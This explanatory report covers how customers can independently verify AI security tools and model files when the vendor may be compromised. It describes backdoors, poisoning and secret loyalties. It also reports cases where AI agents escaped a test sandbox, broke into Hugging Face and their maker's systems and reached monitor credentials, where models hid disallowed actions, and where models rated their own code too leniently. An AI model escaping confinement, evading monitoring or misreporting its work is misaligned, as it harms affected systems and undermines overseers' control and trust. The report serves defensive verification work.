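# Independent verification of AI security tools when the vendor may be compromised

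## What can go wrong when one AI vendor does both the work and the security checks?

An AI security tool is an AI model and the software around it, used to find flaws in code, review changes, read logs or investigate attacks. Many organisations buy these tools from the same company that supplies the AI for their ordinary work. That supplier can be hacked, make a mistake or cheat, and a single problem can affect both the work and the security checks on it. Organisations therefore need independent verification, which means using methods the supplier does not control to check that the tool is the product they were promised and that its findings can be trusted.

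Larkfield, an imaginary payments company, uses three AI models from the same vendor. Most of its code comes from a coding agent, a model that writes and edits software over many steps with little supervision. A second model reviews every change before it goes live. A third, which Larkfield downloaded and runs on its own servers, reads the logs and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack.

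Larkfield has several lines of defence, but how well they protect it depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose the coding agent writes a serious flaw into one change in a hundred, and the reviewer misses one serious flaw in ten. If the misses are unrelated to how the flaws arose, one change in a thousand goes live with a serious flaw. If the same tampering caused both the flaws and the reviewer's failure to detect them, the reviewer catches none of them, and one change in a hundred goes live with a serious flaw. The log reader may then miss the intrusion that follows.

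### What a verdict rests on

Suppose the coding agent writes a change that lets one merchant read another merchant's refunds, and the reviewer answers "no issues found". That answer depends on many components. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued jointly with agencies of seven other countries, lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of an AI supply chain, any of which an attacker could exploit. It also advises organisations to prioritise vendors that perform critical security functions, as Larkfield's vendor does.

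Training data shapes what the reviewer treats as a flaw. If someone has planted examples in which this kind of hole passes as normal, the reviewer may let it through. The weights are the numbers that hold the results of training, so anyone who swaps or edits them has in effect swapped the reviewer. The serving system is the group of vendor machines that load the weights and answer requests. It could run a smaller model than Larkfield pays for, or alter an answer before returning it.

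The harness is the software that connects a model to tools, files and commands. If it skips the vulnerable file, the model may review every other file correctly and still miss the vulnerability. Updates can change any of these parts, so a test that Larkfield ran in March is weak evidence about the reviewer it uses in June. Vendor staff and their keys control all the other parts. The vendor uses a secret signing key to mark its releases as genuine, so anyone who holds that key can make a false release look genuine. The staff who investigate a breach also decide what customers hear about it.

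Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply information security's standard terms for such failures to AI models. Confidentiality means sensitive information stays secret, availability means a system keeps running, and integrity means nobody has changed a model, file or service without authorisation. At Larkfield, a confidentiality failure would expose the company's source code to a stranger. An availability failure would stop the reviewer, and developers would notice within minutes. After an integrity failure, the reviewer would keep answering promptly and in the usual format. Banerjee and Aarne argue that market pressure protects availability, since outages cost vendors revenue, but that integrity gets too little attention.

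The research literature partly supports them. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) classified 120 studies of language models that companies sell as online services. About 44% concerned behavioural integrity, meaning whether a model keeps to its rules when users or outsiders try to manipulate it, and that work mostly assumes the provider is honest. Only 13% concerned service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability combined. Service integrity means whether what the service runs and bills matches the model and usage the customer contracted for.

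### Five kinds of vendor compromise

For Larkfield's purposes, a vendor is compromised whenever what it delivers differs from what it promised. The causes vary, and someone at the vendor may or may not know.

An outside attacker could break in and change a model, an update or a server, and the vendor may not find out for months. Banerjee and Aarne, who write about American national security, consider states the most likely attackers and largely discount criminals, reasoning that ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. That ranking seems less reliable for a company that moves money, since criminals could clearly profit from a reviewer that overlooks one kind of security hole in payment code.

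An insider can do harm without breaking in. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, and junior engineers, who work directly with training data and model weights and attract less attention.

An attacker may poison a vendor's training data without anyone at the vendor knowing, so the vendor could deny any problem in good faith. If the vendor trains on public text and code, an attacker can plant material there without access to the vendor's systems, though the vendor's filters may remove it. Data for the later stages of training comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually requires inside access. Security tools can flag a change to program code, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learnt and leaves no obvious trace.

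The vendor's own AI agents are a newer worry, because they increasingly help to build its products. Banerjee and Aarne describe a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, that tampers with the training of its successor. They thought current models probably could not do this. Lindsey (2026) has since reported, in an update for a research team at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, titled *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. That falls short of tampering with a successor, but it is reason enough to count the vendor's agents among the possible threats.

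Dishonest serving is the case in which the vendor does know. The vendor, or a reseller between it and Larkfield, runs a cheaper or altered model under the promised name, or bills for usage that never took place. The motive is money, and worse security is a side effect. Zhou and colleagues give the broken promise an exact form. Let M* be the model in the contract and S whatever the service actually runs. Service integrity then requires, for every request x in an agreed workload:

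D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

The condition on the left compares probability distributions, because a language model can answer the same request in different ways. The distance D between the distributions of the service's answers and the contracted model's answers must stay within a tolerance ε, which allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. The condition on the right requires the amount billed, c, to equal the published price π of the tokens τ (fragments of words) that the service actually used. A customer who sees only individual answers cannot detect a breach of either condition.

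Banerjee and Aarne also divide integrity attacks by aim into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is a consistent political slant. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. The most serious form is what they call a secret loyalty, in which the model works toward the attacker's goals across many situations without a trigger. They judged that current models lacked the abilities for this but might soon acquire them.

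They rate sabotage as relatively easy to detect through performance monitoring and benchmarks. That seems right for a general loss of ability but doubtful for a security tool. A reviewer that lost only its ability to detect one class of access-control flaw could keep nearly all of its benchmark score. Larkfield could not easily tell whether the cause was sabotage, subversion, or an ordinary weakness of the model.

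### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984) made the best-known argument about corrupted tools in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He asked how far anyone should trust a statement that a program contains no hidden malicious code. His example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so developers used each version to compile the next.

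Thompson first showed that a program can print an exact copy of its own source, along with any amount of extra material. He then showed that a compiler can retain information that its source no longer contains. To add a new special character to the compiler, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the source and compiles it once. The programmer can then remove the number from the source, because the new binary contains it and copies it into every later version of the compiler.

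In the last stage, Thompson used these two facts to plant a backdoor. He changed the compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program also accepted a password he knew. A second change made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes again. After compiling this version once, he could install the binary and restore the clean source. Anyone could then read all the source code of the compiler and the login program, find nothing wrong, recompile both and still get a login program that accepted his password.

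Thompson concluded that no amount of source-code checking protects a user from untrusted code, and that trust in the people who wrote the software may matter more. He added that the trick would work in other tools, down to a processor's microcode, and would be harder to detect at lower levels. His argument shows the limits of source-code inspection but doesn't rule out other kinds of inspection. Diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler for comparison, later gave defenders a partial answer.

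Much of this applies to AI. Even if Larkfield read the source of the harness and the vendor published its training code, neither would learn from this whether the resulting model is sound. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”* (Sutter, 2025), says the corruption of AI models repeats Thompson's attack, because each phase of training builds on compromises from earlier phases.

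The self-copying part also has a counterpart in coding agents that rewrite their own software. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied research systems in which an agent does this repeatedly. In some set-ups, contaminated test material led later versions to write insecure code on ordinary tasks, and the contamination often persisted through further rounds on clean material. Commercial practice is similar. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, largely writes its own later versions, with human review.

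The analogy fails, however, because Thompson's compiler attack would work every time. Roesner and Kohno's contamination took hold only with certain models, flaws and designs, and in one of the three systems only after the researchers had changed the system's internal instructions, which a real attacker could not have done. An attacker therefore cannot count on success, but the same uncertainty makes checking harder. A tool that misbehaves at random in one case out of fifty will show no misbehavior in a twenty-case test about two times in three.

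An AI model is harder to check for tampering than a compiler because it has no readable source. McDanel (2025) points out in *Beyond Trusting Trust* that an analyst can take a compiler's binary apart and find the malicious instructions, which follow fixed logic. A model's behaviour arises from the combined effect of vast tables of numbers, which McDanel considers infeasible to inspect directly at present. Consistent with this, Lindsey reports that the team at Anthropic has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, toward research of more immediate use for safety.

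Larkfield is better off than Thompson's victims in one respect. Thompson's extra password sat in a binary that hardly anyone would read, whereas a coding agent writes source code, so a hole in it is visible to anyone who reads the code. Larkfield can't check the reviewer's output in the same way, because "No issues found" contains no code to inspect.

### Why a tool cannot vouch for itself

Larkfield could ask the reviewer whether anyone has tampered with it. An admission would be useful, but a denial would be almost no evidence either way, because a sound reviewer will say no and so will a compromised one if whoever tampered with it took any care. Under Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each, and for a denial that ratio is close to one. If Larkfield put the chance of compromise at 2% before asking, it should still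 put it at about 2% after a denial.

Even without an attacker, a model that checks its own work may judge it too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate code patches and other actions, sometimes in a fresh session and sometimes directly after the model had produced the work. The models tended to rate the same work as safer and more correct when the conversation presented it as their own. On one coding task, ratings from a fresh session scored 0.99 at distinguishing working patches from broken ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In another setting, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions planted in the code.

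The bias depended mainly on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and telling a model outright that it had written the patch made little difference. Larkfield can therefore avoid much of this bias by running every review in a new session. A new session doesn't protect against a compromise, because it loads the same weights on the same servers. Using the vendor's log reader to check the reviewer is only a little better, because the two may share training data, staff and keys.

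### Where checking stops

A check from outside the tool does more, but it also depends on a source that has to be trusted. Larkfield could check whether its copy of the log reader is genuine by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the one on the vendor's website. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that a match confirms only that the file is the same as the one at its source, and doesn't detect changes made before publication. An attacker who controls the website can also replace both the file and its hash.

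A digital signature shifts reliance to the vendor's key, the people who guard it, the program that checks the signature and the mathematics behind it. Even the mathematics is open to question. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, though the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

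A chain of checks can go on forever, loop back on itself or stop. In practice it stops at a trust root, the party, key or device that the checks rely on but cannot test. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian glossary, gives an international standard's blunter wording, that the component has to behave as expected because nobody can detect when it does not.

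Tests of behaviour also have trust roots. If Larkfield compares the reviewer's answers with a stored set from last year, it is trusting that set, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the comparison is invalid if someone has corrupted it. Customers of a hosted model have even fewer trust roots to choose from. Zhou and colleagues compared 50 defences and found that customers cannot, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider.

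Larkfield has to trust something, but it can partly choose what. A check helps against a particular compromise when whoever caused the compromise can't reach the check's trust root. For example, the vendor's signature guards well against a stranger who tampers with a download, but it gives no protection against an insider who holds the key. Whether a check helps also depends on which claim Larkfield wants to verify, because each of the claims below can be true while another is false.

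| Claim | What Larkfield wants to establish | What can still be wrong if the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Right file | The harness and the log reader on its machines are exactly what the vendor released | The vendor released something corrupt |
| Right model | The hosted reviewer runs the model in the contract, and the bill matches real usage | The contracted model contains a backdoor |
| No hidden behaviour | No trigger turns the model against Larkfield's interests | The model is simply weak and misses flaws |
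| Complete findings | The tool reports every flaw it detects and misses few that a competent reviewer would catch | An intruder at the vendor is reading Larkfield's code |
| Honest incident reports | The vendor discloses what it knows about a breach, promptly and in full | The vendor has not noticed the breach |

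## Have AI vendors and their tools been compromised?

AI vendors and their tools were compromised repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Vendors lost control of keys, code and customer data, attackers spread malicious software under trusted names, and one vendor's own agents took over part of its research systems. People outside the affected company were often the first to notice. None of the cases below involved a model secretly altered to mislead its users, but that kind of compromise is also the least likely to be discovered the way these were.

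### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they found a way out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI described the break-in as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

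Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its staff caught it within days with the help of AI models that sort the company's security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. By then, they had reconstructed the attack with an open-weight model on their own servers, but they did not know whose agents were behind it.

OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on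 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach a week after it happened.

OpenAI had received warnings well before that. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to one of the security tests and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the security tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach 55 days after the first sighting. The company has conceded that some of the early signals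 could have prompted a faster response.

The monitoring worked on 27 June and 5 July, but the people who read the alerts underestimated them. If Larkfield had asked OpenAI in late June whether it had seen signs of a breach, a manager could honestly have said no. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

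The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of part of its research cloud infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The tool raised the alarm that day, but an intruder with such credentials may be able to switch a monitoring tool off or feed it false data, depending on what the credentials permit. A company in that position can't treat a lack of alerts as a sign of safety. Axios also reported that Anthropic and Meta had since said that their models, too, hacked real systems during tests before release.

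### What a customer could have checked

OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or the functionality or availability of its products. It added that the tests ran under different conditions from its commercial services, and that the model mainly responsible was a prototype it had never meant to release.

Suppose Larkfield's reviewer had run on an OpenAI model that month. Larkfield could have confirmed what OpenAI's statement said about availability from its own records of failed requests. It could have tested functionality by sending the reviewer a set of old code changes and comparing the answers with those from June. That would have revealed a large drop in quality, but not necessarily a narrow blind spot. The statement did not mention integrity by name, and neither check could have determined whether it was intact.

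Larkfield could also have looked for misuse of anything it had sent to OpenAI, such as a login attempt with a password that appeared nowhere else. Such an attempt would have cast serious doubt on the statement about customer data, but finding none would have proved little, because a thief may keep stolen data without using it.

Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether any of the secrets in the research systems also gave access to the systems that serve customers. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate what it called key findings, but it did not list those findings. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but Forlini notes that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which left out the takeover of 19 July.

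Outsiders have better grounds for believing OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach than its assurance about what happened inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's own logs matched the account of the breach. Customers had no comparable second source for the assurance, so although it may well be true, they had to take it largely on trust.

Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. This assurance was easier to check, because anyone who had downloaded one of those models before 11 July could compare that copy with the version on the site afterwards.

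### Leaked keys and planted code at other vendors

Other vendors have had more ordinary security failures. An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally published a key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, some apparently trained on SpaceX and Tesla data, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. This was mainly a confidentiality failure, since the key let its holder query the models. It also shows that a vendor can leave a known problem open for two months when the warning goes to the wrong person.

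Hackers have also compromised vendors' own code repositories. In 2026 Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware in them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. The malware stole credentials from people who opened the code in AI coding tools such as Claude Code. A developer who had confirmed that the code came from Microsoft's official account would still have downloaded the malware.

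Attackers can exploit even a vendor's harmless mistake. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code with a routine release. The security company Trend Micro found that within 24 hours criminals had set up fake copies of the leaked code that installed credential-stealing malware.

### Malicious tools under trusted names

On 29 October 2026 a malicious version of the Claude Code extension, which lets developers use the agent inside their editor, appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. It stayed there for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Phorion, a Mac security firm, discovered it, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026).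 The extension collected information about each machine and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. The remote access failed on most machines, partly because of errors in the attacker's code.

In the case of the malicious Claude Code extension for Cursor, the weak point was the marketplace between Anthropic and its customers. The extension appeared under Anthropic's verified publisher account, but Cursor said Anthropic had not made it, according to the Russian news article *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026). A developer who checked the name and publisher would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the extension with the copy Anthropic distributes through its own channels could have exposed the difference, since Cursor found no evidence that the attacker had touched those channels. Microsoft, which analysed the extension, said Anthropic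 had confirmed that nobody had breached its systems, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

Uninstalling the extension did not fully repair the damage. Cursor advised affected developers to disconnect their machines from the network and replace every password and key stored on them. In an earlier case, in 2025, a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a counterfeit extension in Cursor, as described in SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*.

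Attackers have also compromised security tools. Trivy scans software for security problems. It isn't an AI model, but its job resembles that of Larkfield's reviewer. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to AI models. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised both in 2026, according to research by the security firm Wiz, as described by the consultancy Thoughtworks. In each case, attackers used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems.

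A scanner has to read the code it checks, and it often has access to keys for the systems where that code runs. A malicious version can therefore do more harm than most programs, and customers may keep trusting its clean results. A gateway is just as sensitive, because whoever controls it can read prompts and change answers. Microsoft (2026) described a separate case in which an intruder compromised a running LiteLLM gateway.

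*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that by late May 2026 TeamPCP had also got into GitHub's internal code, through a malicious version of another editor extension. That extension had a verified-publisher badge and about 2.2 million installations.

The closest case to model tampering involves Wondershare RepairIt, a consumer program that uses AI to repair damaged photos and videos. In September 2025, researchers at Trend Micro reported that outsiders could overwrite files in the cloud storage where the program got its AI models. An attacker could have replaced a model, and customers' computers would have downloaded the replacement automatically. The researchers did not report that anyone had done so. They said they had warned Wondershare in April and received no reply.

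### Decoy passwords in two million prompts

To look for compromises, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services from July to November 2026. They hid decoys in the prompts, including unique web links and credentials that no legitimate system would use. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that each decoy went into only one request to one provider. If anyone later used a decoy, the team knew which request had leaked and which provider had received it. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* gives the main results.

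The decoys exposed leaks at three or more hosting providers, companies that run AI models for other businesses. In the worst case, attackers stole a couple of hundred decoy keys to Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because these went through the same systems. None of the three providers knew about the breach until Dragos told them, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, a secondary account.

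Moore's team also found problems that required no break-in. Some resellers kept customers' prompts and could read them. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links from more than half of the requests that the team sent to its models between July and October. They also opened the links from about two-thirds of the requests that the team had marked for no data collection or zero data retention, settings that are supposed to stop a provider from keeping prompts. Even with the strictest privacy setting, Larkfield could have had its source code stored by a company it had never heard of.

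The team sent its prompts through OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to providers of hundreds of models. OpenRouter said nobody had breached its own systems. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter removed three providers, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model connections, some as a precaution, and adopted Moore's method for its own checks. The article says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three providers, but ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* identify them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Those three companies have all disclosed leaks, whether or not they are the ones OpenRouter removed.

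| Provider | Its explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Some from June and July 2026 |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that was processing requests | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A configuration error sent some requests to MiniMax, the developer of the model | 28 May to 11 November |

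A vendor's own AI agent, an outside attacker and a mistake caused these incidents, and customers had little chance of noticing any of them from the answers they received. Novita's error lasted five and a half months.

Larkfield could use its own decoys without asking its vendor's permission. If a thief tries a decoy, that proves someone read the prompt, but a careful thief may never touch one, so untouched decoys don't prove that nobody read it. Decoys also can't show whether a service has altered its answers. Moore's prompts went through an intermediary, so his results are probably a poor guide to the leading vendors' direct services. He recommends that organisations run models themselves where they can and otherwise deal directly with a major provider.

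### No deliberately altered models

No leading vendor shipped a production model with a deliberate backdoor in any of these cases, but some of the intruders had access that might have allowed tampering. The attacker at Phala controlled a server that handled customers' requests. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted software package in an internal store with their own version, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other system had run it.

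The lack of reported backdoors in vendors' models is weak evidence that none exist. Investigators discovered most of these compromises through side effects such as the use of a stolen key, strange network activity or a publicly exposed key. A model with a backdoor need not cause any of these. Suppose Larkfield put the chance that its reviewer had a backdoor at 2%, and such side effects had a 5% chance of exposing one. Hearing of no backdoor should then lower Larkfield's estimate only to about 1.9%.

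## How can a customer check the software and model files it installs?

If a vendor signs its releases, Larkfield can check that a file it downloads is exactly the one the vendor released. It can sometimes also check how the vendor built the file. Neither check shows whether the vendor released something corrupt. These checks apply to the coding agent's harness, its editor extension and the log reader, which all run on Larkfield's machines. The hosted reviewer needs different tests, because Larkfield never receives its weights.

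### Hashes, signatures and public logs

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different result, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. However, a matching hash doesn't show who published the file. *Verify release artifacts*, an installation guide from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes this gap in the company's standard Linux installer, which checks the download against a list of hashes but doesn't authenticate the list. Customers who want to authenticate it have to follow a separate procedure that uses a signed list.

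A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a particular key. The vendor keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The vendor's software hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Larkfield's software then hashes its own copy of the file and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. If it does, this shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. Larkfield must also specify whose key it expects, because an attacker can make a valid signature with their own key.

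A transparency log is a public list of signatures. Its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, depends on every entry. Anyone who kept an earlier root can use it to detect changes to the entries it covers. Proving that a log of a billion entries contains a particular signature takes about 30 hashes.

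A public log makes secret releases harder, although an entry in it is no evidence that a file is safe. Suppose a thief with the vendor's key wants to send an altered log reader to Larkfield alone. If Larkfield refuses files without an entry in the public log, the thief has to leave a public record. Someone at the vendor must still read that log and notice a release the company never made.

### One release from build to installation

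ONNX, the project behind a widely used format for exchanging AI models, signs its Python packages through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. A package goes through these steps:

1. ONNX's automated build service turns the source code into an installable package.
2. The build service proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate naming ONNX's code repository.
3. The build service hashes the package and signs the hash with a temporary key. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature.
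4. The build service uploads the package and signature to PyPI, the public index of Python packages.
5. The user's verification tool hashes the download, checks the signature and the log record, and confirms that the certificate names ONNX's repository.

Many vendors use one signing key for years, which gives thieves more time to copy it. Sigstore avoids long-lived vendor keys, but an attacker who takes over the repository or the build service can still obtain genuine certificates. Users also have to trust Sigstore's own keys, which its *Security model* calls the trust root.

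If an attacker controls the build service, the service signs the malicious package as usual and every later step succeeds. In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, intruders altered the software company's build process, and the company signed the resulting updates and sent them to thousands of customers. Better protection of the signing key would not have prevented the breach, although CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, cites SolarWinds as a case of a leaked key.

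| What the attacker controls | Result of the signature check | What could still expose the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The download site | Fails | The failed check is enough |
| A long-lived signing key | Passes | A log entry the vendor doesn't recognise, or a missing build record |
| The build system | Passes | An independent rebuild from the source code |
| The source code or the model's training | Passes | Reading the code, or testing how the model behaves |

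### Build records and independent rebuilding

Build provenance is a record of which source code, build service and inputs produced a file. The SLSA framework, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), grades how hard that record is to forge. At level 0 there is no record. At level 1 the vendor supplies one, but it may be unsigned and easy to fake. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. At level 3 the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the build instructions, so that malicious ones can't forge the record. Even at level 3, customers have to trust the operator of the build service, and the source code may be malicious.

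Some AI vendors already publish such records. In September 2025, OpenAI added a provenance badge to the package for its coding agent, Codex, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Larkfield's developers can check the signatures on npm packages with one command, as GitLab's *Use Sigstore for keyless signing and verification* explains.

A customer can use reproducible builds to catch a corrupted build system. Independent parties compile the same source code and compare their results with the released file, bit for bit. If they match, an attacker could have added hidden code during the release build only by corrupting the independent builds as well. Thompson's compiler attack could do that if everyone started with the same infected compiler. Developers of Debian, a version of Linux, have made over 96% of its packages reproducible in continuous tests, largely by removing incidental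 differences such as timestamps and folder names. Larkfield can't use this method on a commercial harness unless the vendor publishes the source code or lets an outsider rebuild it.

### Lists of ingredients

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and now also cover models, datasets and licences. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require such lists for AI systems. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, Larkfield can search its lists for models trained on that dataset.

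This information is often missing for public models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automated tool to generate lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69. Basic identifying fields were always present, but only 39% of the lists named a dataset. The section for AI-specific information, such as limitations and evaluations, averaged about 20% complete. The scores partly reflect what the tool could extract, and they measure whether fields are filled in, not whether the contents are true.

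Sharif notes in a draft internet standard from August 2026 that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's history without cryptographic proof. A signature would show who wrote the record, but a vendor that doesn't know its data is poisoned would still sign an inaccurate record.

### Signing a whole model

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files, including the weights, settings and a tokenizer that splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign these files together. The publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes, signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file. Before loading the model, Larkfield would check the signature on the list, hash its own copies of the files and compare those hashes with the list.

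Checking files against the list protects only the files on it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and other supporting files, which publishers often leave unsigned. A template is text that software wraps around each request before the model receives it, so an altered template could change the log reader's instructions without changing its weights. Signing the whole folder and checking it at the time of use stops the attack, but according to the study, publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

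CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. Signing then still doesn't reveal sabotage during training, because the signature would be valid even if the model had already been corrupted. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI security group, mentions interns who corrupted a saved model partway through other interns' training.

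Use of model signing is growing but still patchy. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes how Google's Kaggle hub has built signing into its upload process, using the uploader's account as the identity. This protects against impostors who use a well-known publisher's name, but probably not against someone who has taken over the publisher's real account. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) adds IBM and Cohere to the adopters. In July 2026 Maruseac said that other hubs, the main software for running models, and tools that download models automatically had not yet adopted it. Until they do, most customers have to check signatures themselves, which they can do only if the publisher has signed the model.

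### Compressed models

Suppose the log reader is too large for Larkfield's servers, so Larkfield downloads a compressed copy. Quantisation, the usual method, stores each weight in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16. Someone other than the model's developer usually makes the copy. The developer's signature covers only the original, and a signature from the person who compressed the model shows only who made the copy. Larkfield would have to repeat the compression and compare the files to find out whether the copy is faithful.

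*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders can repeat the compression used to produce published model files. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a format for running models locally, 198 had usable files. None disclosed everything needed to repeat the compression under known conditions. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but none fully recorded the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings. The GGUF format has no field for this build environment. Only 19 repositories gave the version of the compression software.

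The difficulty comes from rounding. The software divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight w as a small whole number q, so that w ≈ s × q, where s is a scale shared by the block (some formats also add an offset). It tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. The calculation has many steps of the form a × b + c. Some builds round once, after the addition, while others also round after the multiplication. The results differ very slightly, but when two scales have nearly the same error, that difference can change which one the software picks. The stored numbers then change too, so two honest people can start with the same model and get different files.

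Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four well-documented repositories. Using only the published information, they matched one. After they added the publisher's choice of format for each part of the model and the right rounding setting, the weights matched exactly in seven of the eight files on x86 processors, the kind in most servers, and in five on Arm processors. In a separate test, turning off the combined multiply-and-add operation made the two platforms produce identical files in all four formats tested. This raised the model's prediction error by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, the software did not turn the operation off by default.

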